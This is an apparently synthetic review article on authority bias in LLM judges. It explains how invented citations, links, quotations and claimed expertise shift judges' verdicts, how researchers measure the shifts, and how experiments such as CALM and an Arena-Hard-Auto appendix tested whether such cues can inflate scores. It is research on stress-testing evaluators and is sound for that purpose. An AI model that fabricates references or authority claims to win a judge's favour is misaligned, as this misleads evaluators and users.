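# Fabricated citations and claimed expertise as authority cues for LLM judges

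## What a model judge is and what counts as an authority cue

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models, and most of the questions are open-ended, such as requests for advice or an explanation, with no answer key. Human graders can handle such questions, but they are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 developers have given much of the work to models. This creates a risk, because an answer that ends with a reference, or whose author claims to be a professor, looks more credible than the same answer without the reference or claim. If a judge rewards that appearance alone, an invented reference raises the score as much as a real one.

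### The judging prompt

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied the method systematically early on and published their prompts. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, marked A and B, and replies with A, B or a tie. In single scoring, it receives one answer and replies with a number from 1 to 10. Both prompts contain instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider six qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), and give a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The pairwise prompt also includes warnings against three known distractions: the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Neither prompt has a line about references, sources or credentials.

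These prompts are still in use. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a version of the pairwise prompt as the standard for prompted judges on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks judges and reward models. Newer templates tend to be shorter but have the same basic structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one in which the judge reasons step by step and gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

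In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than comparisons do when someone swaps the judge model. A third variant adds a model solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics problems. Researchers call this solution a "reference answer", a term unrelated to bibliographic references.

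### What the judge has in front of it

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) write the judge's whole input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q the question and R the response. For a pairwise comparison it becomes (I, Q, R₁, R₂). *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses the same inputs as its baseline. These inputs do not include the papers, books or web pages that a response cites, and a typical judge has no search tool, so it can assess a citation only by what it retained about the work from training and by how the citation looks.

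This holds even when the prompt mentions citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of cited answers to scientific questions, using a prompt that listed "appropriate use of citations" among the criteria. The judges could not open the sources, although the human annotators who had earlier voted on the same pairs could. One of the few defects a judge can find from the text alone is a clerical error in which a numbered citation has no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry has no citation pointing to it. Hou and colleagues count these errors separately.

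Some set-ups give the judge more than the answer alone. The judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), for instance, received the texts of cited documents or a publisher's record of which documents were still in force. Such set-ups are exceptions, and their judges have a different task from judges that see only the answer.

### Where the verdicts go

Model judges are most visibly used in benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge pick the better of two outputs and uses the picks to rank models on a leaderboard. The judge prompt, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces, states this purpose. A quirk in such a judge puts models in the wrong order. The same quirk is more serious in training, where it can affect what the next model learns to write.

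Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers with the better one labelled, making the model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on these labels and, as *FairJudge* (2026) notes, needs no explicit reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces those that score well. When the scores come from a model fitted to human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,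 or RLHF. Developers mix and repeat these stages, and some writers also count RLHF as a form of preference optimisation.

An LLM judge can supply the labels in the second stage or the scores in the third. Pairwise verdicts suit labelling, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats pairwise judging as central to preference collection and links single scoring to reward modelling and rubric-based grading. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists learning from AI feedback and model evaluation as main applications of pairwise judges.

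### Judges and reward models

A reward model does a similar job, but developers train it specifically on preference data to give each answer a score, which they then use in training. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes it as a learned function R(q, a) that takes a query q and an answer a and returns a single number. In the usual formulation, the model's probability that a₁ beats a₂ is σ(R(q, a₁) − R(q, a₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model's own training adjusts R to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible, which pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

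An LLM judge takes its criteria from a plain-language prompt that anyone can read or edit, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from the preferences in its training data. A reward model also usually gives no explanation with its score. If the people or models who labelled the data tended to choose answers with references, the reward model may have learned to favour them without any written rule to do so.

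The line between LLM judges and reward models has begun to blur. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges that reply in words but were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when their verdict matched a recorded preference. Skywork-Critic-70B, one of the four judges in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, is a "generative reward model" of this sort. The other three had no training specifically for judging. It seems most useful to call a model an LLM judge when it answers a judging prompt with a verdict, and to say separately whether it was trained on preferences.

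### Kinds of authority cue

An authority cue is a sign of credibility added to an answer without changing its substance. The table shows one short answer on its own and then with each of six cues. Every person, title and journal in it is invented.

| Cue | The answer |
|---|---|
| None | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. |
| Reference-list entry | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. References: M. Halvorsen and T. Oduya, "Boiling points at altitude", Journal of Alpine Physics 12, 2016. |
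| Inline citation | According to Halvorsen and Oduya (2016), water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. |
| Link | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. Source: (a web address containing the words "altitude" and "boiling") |
| Book with page number | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. See L. Brandt, Heat and Pressure in the Mountain Kitchen, 2009, p. 212. |
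| Quotation from a named figure | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. "Up there the kettle is always early," as (name of a famous physicist) said in 1987. |
| Claim of expertise | I have taught thermodynamics at a university for twenty years. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. |

The first five cues refer to something outside the answer that a reader could in principle look up, but the claim of expertise usually doesn't. If a language model wrote the answer, that claim is also false.

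Researchers can produce most of these cues mechanically. Ye and colleagues gave a language model templates for three of them. The book template consists of a random surname and initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title built from the question's keywords and a random page number. The link template is an address built from keywords. The "quote" template includes the real name of a very famous politician or scientist, a year and a mention of an interview on the topic, but no quoted words. That makes it a fairly pure cue, since a real quotation can change the content of the answer by adding an argument or a fact.

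Authority bias is a judge's tendency to give an authority cue more credit than it is worth as evidence. A citation can be worth something even to a grader who cannot open it, and how much it is worth helps determine when a changed verdict is an error. Ye and colleagues define authority bias more narrowly, as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures regardless of the evidence, although two of the three cues they tested were books and links.

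Length, formatting and claims of popularity can also influence a judge and are easy to confuse with authority. Zheng and colleagues use "verbosity bias" for a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. Formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, changes an answer's layout but makes no claim about who or what supports it. A statement that most people favour an answer appeals to popularity rather than expertise, and Ye and colleagues treat it separately as the bandwagon effect.

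### Four states of a citation

A citation can be in one of four states, depending on facts outside the answer. It may be real and supporting, meaning the work exists and backs the claim. It may be real but unsupporting, as when the sentence about boiling water cites a real paper on mountain weather that never mentions boiling. It may be real with wrong details, meaning the work exists but the citation gives the wrong authors, year, journal or identifier. Or it may be fabricated, meaning no such work exists.

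Checking that a cited paper exists is separate from checking that it supports the claim, and most audits of machine-written references check only that it exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, call a reference "verifiable" when its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper. They state that they did not test whether the paper supported the passage, so some of their verifiable references may well not support the passages that cite them. A citation can also have wrong details and fail to support its claim.

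Researchers disagree about whether a reference that pairs a real title with another work's authors is fabricated or is a real citation with a mistake in it, and their counts depend on the answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references for titles that do not exist, so their total excludes real titles with the wrong authors. Topaz and colleagues also don't class such a reference as fabricated, and they record the wrong names under a separate measure of accuracy. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) puts it in a separate class, "metadata mismatch". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) treats a real title with inconsistent authors only as a candidate hallucination, and calls a reference hallucinated when repeated manual searches find no valid record and some of the details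 are demonstrably false.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, take the opposite approach. They compare five fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year) with the scholarly record and label a reference "fake" if any field is inconsistent, though their matching rules allow variant spellings of names and differences between a preprint and its published version. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, also counts partly false references as hallucinated. He sorts 100 suspect citations from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, into types, one of which mixes real and false elements. One example of this type cites a real paper on testing language models' reasoning but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who was not one of them and names the wrong conference.

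The measured rate of fabrication depends heavily on how a fabricated reference is defined. Topaz and colleagues judged references by title and counted 55.4% of all responses as fabricated. Only 14.9% were correct in every field, and in 1.7% the model declined to give a reference, so counting an error in any field as fabrication would raise the rate to about 83% for the same responses. Among the verifiable references whose authorship they could check, only about half had the right author list, and most of the others had a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

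The title rule is the better one for studying judges because a reader can look up a real title and compare the work with the claim, even if the listed authors are wrong. A citation with a real title and wrong authors therefore belongs with real citations that have wrong details. If the title does not exist, the reader has no work to compare with the claim. The rule also counts a citation as fabricated when its title and authors match no work but its identifier opens an unrelated paper. Ansari calls this type "identifier hijacking" and rates it as very hard to detect because the link works.

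The rule does not cover citations that give no title. In the larger of the two datasets Hou and colleagues used, the answers cite by author and year, as in "Li et al. 2025". A judge that receives only the answer's text sees a surname and a date, which look the same whether the work is sound, irrelevant, misattributed or imaginary.

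## Measuring a shifted verdict and deciding when it is an error

To measure authority bias, researchers add an authority cue, such as a fabricated citation, to an answer and keep the rest of the answer fixed. Comparing the scores of cited and uncited answers in an ordinary benchmark reveals little about this bias, because the cited answers may also be longer, better researched or written by a stronger model. Adding the cue shows whether it changed the judge's verdict, but showing that the change was an error requires a separate argument.

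### The matched test

Write J for the judge and g(R) for the answer R after a researcher has added a cue to it. In single scoring, the test compares two verdicts on the same question:

y = J(I, Q, R) and ŷ = J(I, Q, g(R))

In pairwise comparison, the test adds the cue to one of the two answers and compares the original verdict, y = J(I, Q, R₁, R₂), with the new one, ŷ = J(I, Q, R₁, g(R₂)). Ye and colleagues require that g change the answer noticeably without affecting its correctness, and that it preserve the meaning as far as possible. They treat any difference between y and ŷ as a sign of bias.

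Judges sometimes contradict themselves on identical input, so Ye and colleagues also run the unchanged prompt a second time, which gives a verdict y′. Over N cases, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

RR = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[y′ᵢ = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Both rates compare the same judge's verdicts with and without the change. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how noisy text affects judges, uses the same kind of baseline. Judges differ in their leanings even on clean text, and a shared answer key would mix those differences with the effect of the change. Because the rates measure only stability, a judge can be wrong both times and still count as robust.

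### How many changes noise explains

Take an invented example with 150 pairs, a robustness rate of 0.80 and a consistency rate of 0.95. After the researcher adds a citation to one answer in each pair, 30 verdicts change. Repeating the original prompts changes 5% of verdicts, or about 7.5, so noise explains roughly a quarter of the 30. The remaining 22.5 verdicts are 15% of the pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a rerun of the tests by Ye and colleagues on newer judges, call this remainder the excess:

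E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The excess is a cautious figure. When only two verdicts are possible, a random change can undo a change that the cue caused, and the verdict then looks stable. Let the cue alone change a share q of verdicts and chance alone a share r = 1 − CR. If the two act independently, a verdict ends up different only when exactly one of them acts:

1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

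Subtracting r from both sides gives E = q(1 − 2r) = q(2CR − 1). In the example, q is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.167, so the cue changed 25 verdicts, not 22.5. Lukassen and colleagues show that E never exceeds q, even without independence, as long as chance changes verdicts as often on cued prompts as on repeated ones. They report E rather than the corrected figure because independence probably doesn't hold, in which case the correction would overshoot.

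A consistency rate of 0.95 is fairly good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that pairwise verdicts on identical inputs flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time for 28% of the questions. That much noise could produce 20 or more of the 30 changes in the example. Reducing the randomness of the judge's output only partly helps. The pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 prompts at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten prompts, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, for an overall flip rate of 6.4%.

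A robustness rate is hard to interpret without its consistency rate. In the study by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's consistency rate was 0.856, only slightly above its robustness rate of 0.846 under invented citations, which on its own would suggest a moderate bias. That study also used a single consistency rate for a dataset of 439 pairs, although the citation test used only 150. Lukassen and colleagues compute the consistency rate separately for each test, over the same prompts as the robustness rate.

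Small samples also add uncertainty. If each pair has a 5% chance of a random change, the number of changes in 150 pairs would usually fall between 2 and 13. Lukassen and colleagues handle this with a permutation test. If the cue has no effect, a cued prompt is equivalent to another repetition of the original, so they randomly choose which of an item's verdicts counts as the repetition and recompute the excess. They do this 10,000 times to see how often chance matches the observed value.

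In the study, a result counts as a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess also lies above 5 points. This margin matters a good deal for very consistent judges. Eight of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Of the 88 pairings of these models with tests of irrelevant cues of all kinds, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 cleared the 5-point margin.

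### Which way the verdicts moved

A robustness rate treats a switch towards the cited answer and a switch away from it as the same event. The signed shift in win rate separates them. If a verdicts switch to the cited answer and b switch away from it,

signed shift = (a − b)/N

which equals the cited answer's win rate after the cue minus its win rate before. Random changes cancel out of this figure on average, since a repeated judgement is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A. They make it less precise, but they don't push it in either direction.

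The table splits the 30 changes in the invented example in three ways. For the last two columns, we assume that one answer in each pair is wrong and that the judge picked the right one in 120 of the 150 pairs (80%) before the researcher added anything.

| Invented judge | Switches to cited answer | Switches away | RR | Signed shift | Accuracy, citation on wrong answer | Accuracy, citation on right answer |
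|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards citations | 27 | 3 | 0.80 | +16 points | 64% | 96% |
| Reacts both ways | 15 | 15 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Punishes citations | 3 | 27 | 0.80 | −16 points | 96% | 64% |

Real judges can also have the same robustness rate but shift in opposite directions. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the worse answer of each pair and found a robustness rate of 0.84 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. With the citations, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 12 percentage points more often, while GPT-4o chose it 13 points less often.

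*When Noise Fabricates Bias* tests for direction with a two-sided binomial test of whether the two kinds of switch are equally common. A split of 27 to 3 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. A split of 20 to 10, or a more lopsided one, would arise about once in ten, so that result could be luck in a study of this size. The test assumes independent cases, but three citations tried on the same pair are not independent, so Lukassen and colleagues resample whole items when they compute their intervals.

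The signed shift can mislead when reported alone. The second judge in the table might reward book citations and penalize clumsy links, and its average signed shift would still be zero. A study needs to report both the excess and the signed shift, preferably for each kind of citation.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a related measure, the verdict shift rate. The judge sees two answers with different cue labels, then the same answers with the labels exchanged. The rate is the difference in how often it picks the first answer. Exchanging the labels keeps the total amount of added text constant. But the comparison includes no unlabeled answer, so it can't show whether one label helped or the other hurt.

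All of these measures miss shifts too small to change the choice. The typed decision models reveal such shifts because they return probabilities. When Lukassen and colleagues added a citation to the worse answer, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts, about as often as it changed the verdict. These smaller shifts don't affect a ranking by wins, but they count in full in training if the score itself is the reward. For single scoring, the natural measure is the mean change in score, which also captures small shifts.

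### Loss of accuracy

A changed verdict is plainly harmful when the judge leaves a right answer for a wrong one. Where the researchers know which answer is right, they can compute

accuracy loss = (share of right answers chosen before the cue) − (share chosen after)

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) contains answer pairs built for this purpose. One pair is about what happens if a phone stays on the charger past 100%. The right answer, stated plainly, is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die. Attributing a wrong verdict to the citation also requires the judge's verdict on the same false claim without the citation, since some judges may accept the claim either way.

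A test that puts the citation only on wrong answers, or only on right ones, can't separate good judgement from a tendency to avoid citations. If the citation is always on the wrong answer, the accuracy loss equals the signed shift, and a judge that avoids every citation scores well. The table's third judge reaches 96% this way and drops to 64% when the citation moves to the right answer. Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in the five LLM judges from 2026 that they tested. The median judge picked the better answer 67% of the time with no citation, 89% with an invented citation on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. They don't count the rise to 89% as better judging, because the verdicts were responding to the citation rather than the quality of the answers. "Better" here means the answer preferred in a training dataset, which isn't always the correct one, but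 the point about placement holds regardless.

### What a citation is worth unchecked

Even a grader who can't open any source may have reason to credit a citation, because people and models who know what they are talking about may cite more often than those who don't. The likelihood ratio expresses how much a citation is worth as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(citation | correct answer) / P(citation | wrong answer)

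By Bayes' rule, the grader multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by this ratio. In an illustrative case where 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones carry citations, the ratio is 2, and a grader who gave an answer a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to 67% on seeing a citation. A missing citation is also evidence, with a ratio of 40/70, or about 0.57, which lowers the same 50% estimate to 36%.

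When one answer in a pair is right, the other is wrong, and only one has a citation, the citation on one answer and its absence from the other are both evidence. If the two answers acquired their citations independently, the chance of this pattern is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 when the cited answer is right and 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 when it is wrong. The ratio is 3.5, so a grader with no other evidence should give the cited answer a 78% chance of being right.

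Now suppose that 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong answers carry citations. The ratio is 1, so the grader learns nothing from whether an answer has a citation. Checking the citation can make it informative again. If the source exists and backs the claim for 90% of the correct answers that cite one and 30% of the wrong ones, a passed check triples the odds that the answer is correct, raising an even chance to 75%. A failed check divides the odds by seven, lowering an even chance to 12.5%.

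The ratio can change with the population of answers. Citations may have been good evidence when careful human writers added them, but a language model can easily attach one to any sentence. A judge that learned to credit citations from human-written text may keep crediting them in model-written text, where they are much weaker evidence.

This makes a matched test harder to interpret. The researcher attaches citations regardless of whether the answer is right, so the ratio in the test is 1 by construction. A judge whose rule works well in a population with a ratio of 2 will still shift its verdicts in the test. The shift shows that the judge uses the cue, but whether this is authority bias depends on how informative the cue is where the judge is used.

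The size of the response helps show whether it is an error. With a pairwise ratio of 3.5, a grader should switch to the cited answer only if it had already given that answer at least a 22% chance. Overturning a verdict held with 95% confidence would take a ratio of 19. So a judge that switches only on close calls may be weighing the citation sensibly, but one that gives up confident verdicts for an unchecked reference probably isn't. Most LLM judges return only a letter, though a researcher can also ask for a probability. In the typed decision models, most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried mainly affected close calls: 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A citation on the better answer was one of two exceptions. It overturned even confident verdicts, but the models were switching away from the cited answer.

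### Whether an unbiased verdict should stay put

The robustness rate is based on the assumption that an unbiased judge gives the same verdict with and without the cue. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges in software engineering, adopts this assumption by defining robustness as invariance under changes that don't affect meaning, and bias as a systematic violation of that invariance. The assumption is sound for a change of font but doubtful for a fabricated citation, which makes a factual claim that a certain work exists and supports the sentence. Because that claim is false, adding the citation makes the answer less accurate, and the standard judging prompts list accuracy among the qualities to assess.

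A judge that detects a fabricated citation ought to lower the score of the answer containing it. If the judge had preferred that answer by a small margin, the lower score will change the verdict and reduce the robustness rate. The judge that detects the most fabrications in a study could therefore have the worst robustness rate, while a judge that always answers "A" gets a perfect 1.00.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge, they argue, must change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict and keep it when the edit is harmless, meaning that the correct verdict stays the same. They prove that how well a judge meets one requirement puts no limit on how badly it can fail the other. They also measured both for seven judges of whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. At a matched level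 of stability, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues also point out that which edits are harmless depends on the criterion, so a change in an answer's tone is harmless when the judge is assessing accuracy but not when it is assessing tone.

An earlier experiment shows that a judge's scores can be too stable. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues changed one important fact in every response of a strong model and had an LLM judge score the responses again. The model's benchmark score fell by 13%. When another model rewrote the responses in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, the score fell by 96%. The judge was at fault because its scores changed far less in response to factual errors than to sarcasm.

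The objection seems to justify changing what researchers count as an error, but it doesn't excuse every shift. A judge that raises a score because of an invented reference is still making an error. At best, it is following a rule that is reasonable where citations are informative but fails in this case. Falling scores are harder to interpret. One of the invented quotations in the test by Lukassen and colleagues has Nelson Mandela explaining, in a 1994 interview, that the last step in a sequence about a young bird is that it leaves its nest. A judge could mark this down because it recognised the quotation as fake, because the addition was absurd, or because it penalises citations of any kind. Lukassen and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between these explanations, since every citation they used was invented.

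### Designs that separate the cases

The premise is also doubtful for genuine citations. A real, relevant reference lets the reader check the claim and read more, so a judge is right to reward it on a criterion such as helpfulness. A test that contains only invented references can't distinguish a judge that rewards useful references but can't detect fakes from one that rewards anything formatted like a citation.

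The remedy is to vary whether the citation is genuine. The researcher takes one answer and attaches a real supporting citation, a real unsupporting one and a fabricated one, all in the same format and of about the same length, and compares each with the bare answer. Different judges should then leave different patterns:

| Judge | Real and supporting | Real but unsupporting | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
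| Credits any citation | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |
| Dislikes any citation | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Detects only works that don't exist | Rises or stays | Rises or stays | Score falls |
| Detects missing support as well | Rises or stays | Score falls | Score falls |

The difference between the columns shows whether a judge treats real and fabricated citations differently. A judge with a robustness rate of 0.80 and the same signed shift in both columns does not distinguish between them, whether or not judges should reward references in general.

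The test should also vary whether the answer is true, independently of whether the citation is real. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 220,564 prompts, which presents true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. It measures how often models hallucinate in response, not how judges score answers, so its results don't bear directly on authority bias, but the same design would work for testing judges. A false claim with a real citation would show whether the reference leads the judge to accept a claim it would otherwise reject, and a true claim with a fabricated citation would show whether the judge marks down a correct answer for the fabrication.

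Two further controls would help. One is to add neutral text of the same length, which would show how much of the shift comes from adding any text at all. Lukassen and colleagues do something similar in their test of identity labels, where a note that an assistant is a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes naming minority groups. The other is to vary how well known the real works are. If a judge without a search tool gives an obscure real paper and a plausible invented one equal scores, that reflects the information it had more than how it weighed that information. Rerunning the same items with the sources supplied would show whether the judge uses the evidence when it is available.

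## Experiments with invented references, links and book citations

Researchers have tested how citations affect LLM judges several times since 2024, with results that seem to conflict. Invented citations changed many verdicts in one well-known experiment, but in another from the previous month, adding references cut an answer's score by about half. The two experiments measured different things, which helps explain the difference.

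### Six judges and an invented source

Ye and colleagues published their authority test in October 2024 as one of twelve bias tests in a framework called CALM. They took the test's three kinds of cue (book citations, links and quotations) from an earlier 2024 experiment by Guiming Hardy Chen and co-authors. Ye and colleagues describe that experiment as showing that fabricated citations could disrupt the accuracy of LLM judges.

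The test used 150 pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which include code, role-play and questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4-Turbo invented a source for each question, and a script added it in round brackets at the end of one answer, which is the weaker one in the paper's examples. The prompts contained only the question, so the citation fits the topic but has no particular connection to the answer's claims.

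The six judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The table gives each judge's consistency rate on unchanged prompts, its robustness rate across all citations, the difference between the two, and its robustness rate for each kind of citation.

| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Excess changes | Book | Quotation | Link |
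|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.906 | 0.662 | 24.4 points | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.787 | 13.8 points | 0.800 | 0.747 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.904 | 0.779 | 12.5 points | 0.785 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.796 | 8.8 points | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.865 | 5.0 points | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.846 | 1.0 point | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.855 |

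GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about a third of its verdicts when a citation was added, compared with 9% when the input stayed the same. With 150 pairs, a robustness rate near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, and pooling three citations per pair narrows this only somewhat. The increase over the baseline is too large to be chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4-Turbo, and borderline for Claude, at 5 points.

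Links had the least effect on every judge. Averaged over the six judges, the robustness rate was 0.82 for links, 0.78 for books and 0.77 for quotations. Ye and colleagues suggest that links matter less because they are concise and familiar to models. The difference may also arise because the book and quotation templates make more specific claims than a bare web address does.

The choice of answer pairs also affects these numbers. Ye and colleagues note that the answers in their preference pairs are often close in quality, which makes a verdict easier to change. The same citation would probably change fewer verdicts if one answer in each pair were clearly better.

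### How much of the change is about authority

Another CALM test gives a rough idea of the effect of an irrelevant addition by putting a meaningless sentence into the judge's prompt, for example that Assistant A loves eating pasta. The average robustness rate was 0.785, compared with 0.789 for invented citations, and the two rates were within two points of each other for four of the six judges. This isn't a proper control, because the pasta sentence went into the prompt rather than an answer, and the test used all 439 pairs. The two additions may also have changed different verdicts. Still, it seems quite possible that a good part of the citation effect comes from adding any text at all.

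False popularity affected most of the judges more than false authority did. When the prompt contained a statement that most people preferred one answer, the average robustness rate fell to 0.69. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge least affected by invented citations, had the lowest rate of the six on this test, at 0.61.

CALM's robustness rates also don't show which way the verdicts moved. Ye and colleagues call authority an "explicit" bias, meaning that the judge openly states its preference for the cited answer. Their example asks whether extreme poverty has increased. Both answers say that it has fallen, but Answer A explains why many people believe otherwise, while Answer B gives World Bank figures. GPT-3.5 Turbo first chose A for its extra context. After the researchers added an invented link to B, the model chose B and praised it for citing World Bank statistics.

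Ye and colleagues say the judge gave the fake reference as its justification, but the judge's explanation never mentions the link, and the World Bank figures were in B from the start. This judge also reverses about one verdict in eleven with no edit, so a single reversal is weak evidence that the link was responsible.

The 2026 rerun by Lukassen and colleagues fills part of this gap. As the previous section described, GPT-3.5 Turbo moved towards the cited answer and GPT-4o moved away from it. If GPT-4o behaved the same way in 2024, its 13.8 points of excess changes were mostly moves away from the cited answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness rate was also 0.84 in the rerun, well above the original 0.66, so the largest effect in the table may not be very reliable.

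### References that lowered scores

In an appendix to their September 2024 paper, Feuer and colleagues took a benchmark developer's point of view and asked whether someone could raise a model's score just by adding references to its answers.

They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model on a five-point scale, then compares them again in the opposite order, and the benchmark converts the results into a win rate. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The researchers tried two ways of adding references:

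- **A list at the end.** They sorted 250 categories of question into 11 broad subjects, such as web development or cybersecurity. For each subject they collected verified academic papers, official documentation and tutorials, and they appended these to the answers. The score fell by 49%.
- **Citations throughout the text.** They collected GPT-4's answers to the same questions and found five to seven references related to each. They then distributed these through the answers under test, in the citation style of the Modern Language Association. They hoped that references suited to a GPT-4 answer would seem less irrelevant to the judge. The score fell by 48%.

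These losses are relative to the original score, so a 49% loss would reduce a 20% win rate to about 10%. In many cases the judge gave "unnecessary" citations as a reason for marking the answer down.

The appendix describes judges as "robust" to these tricks, which is true in the sense that the tricks didn't raise scores. But by the standard of the robustness rate, a judge whose scores fall by half is very unstable. The references lowered scores nearly four times as much as factual errors did in the paper's main experiment (13%), which used the same judge but a different model's answers.

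Some penalty may have been fair, though it is unclear whether halving the score was justified. A general list of web development tutorials makes an answer longer without helping someone with a specific question. The judging template for the paper's main experiments also lists conciseness as a criterion, with the instruction that answers should not contain unnecessary details. If the appendix used the same template, the judge's complaint was partly based on its instructions.

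### Why the two experiments disagree

Whether the sources were genuine probably explains little. The references in CALM were all invented. Feuer and colleagues verified the references in their appended lists, yet these did badly.

Relevance seems more important. A CALM citation is at least about the question. The references in the Arena-Hard-Auto experiment matched either a whole subject area or another model's answer, so many were probably real but did not support the answer they were attached to. A judge could notice a poor fit from the text alone.

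The additions also differed in size and placement. CALM added one source in brackets at the end, which is easy to miss. A reference list or half a dozen formal citations spread through the text changes an answer's appearance much more, and adds more text that a judge could penalize as padding.

Differences in judge and measure may also explain much of the conflict. GPT-4o, which is in the same family as GPT-4o-mini, moved away from answers with citations in the rerun. Such a move counts as a changed verdict in a robustness rate but lowers the score in Arena-Hard-Auto. GPT-4o's robustness rate of 0.787 in CALM and the 49% loss with GPT-4o-mini as judge could both come from the same tendency to judge against answers with citations.

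This is only a plausible explanation. The experiments differ in all of these respects at once, and neither changes one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Feuer and colleagues leave open the possibility that a more precise attack could still exploit authority bias.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

The judges in both experiments wrote at most a fairly short explanation before their verdict. Many newer models first produce a long chain of reasoning, which might help them detect that an authority cue adds nothing.

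Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* with two matched pairs of models. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, a reasoning model built on it. They also tested a fifth judge, GPT-4o, which does not use long reasoning.

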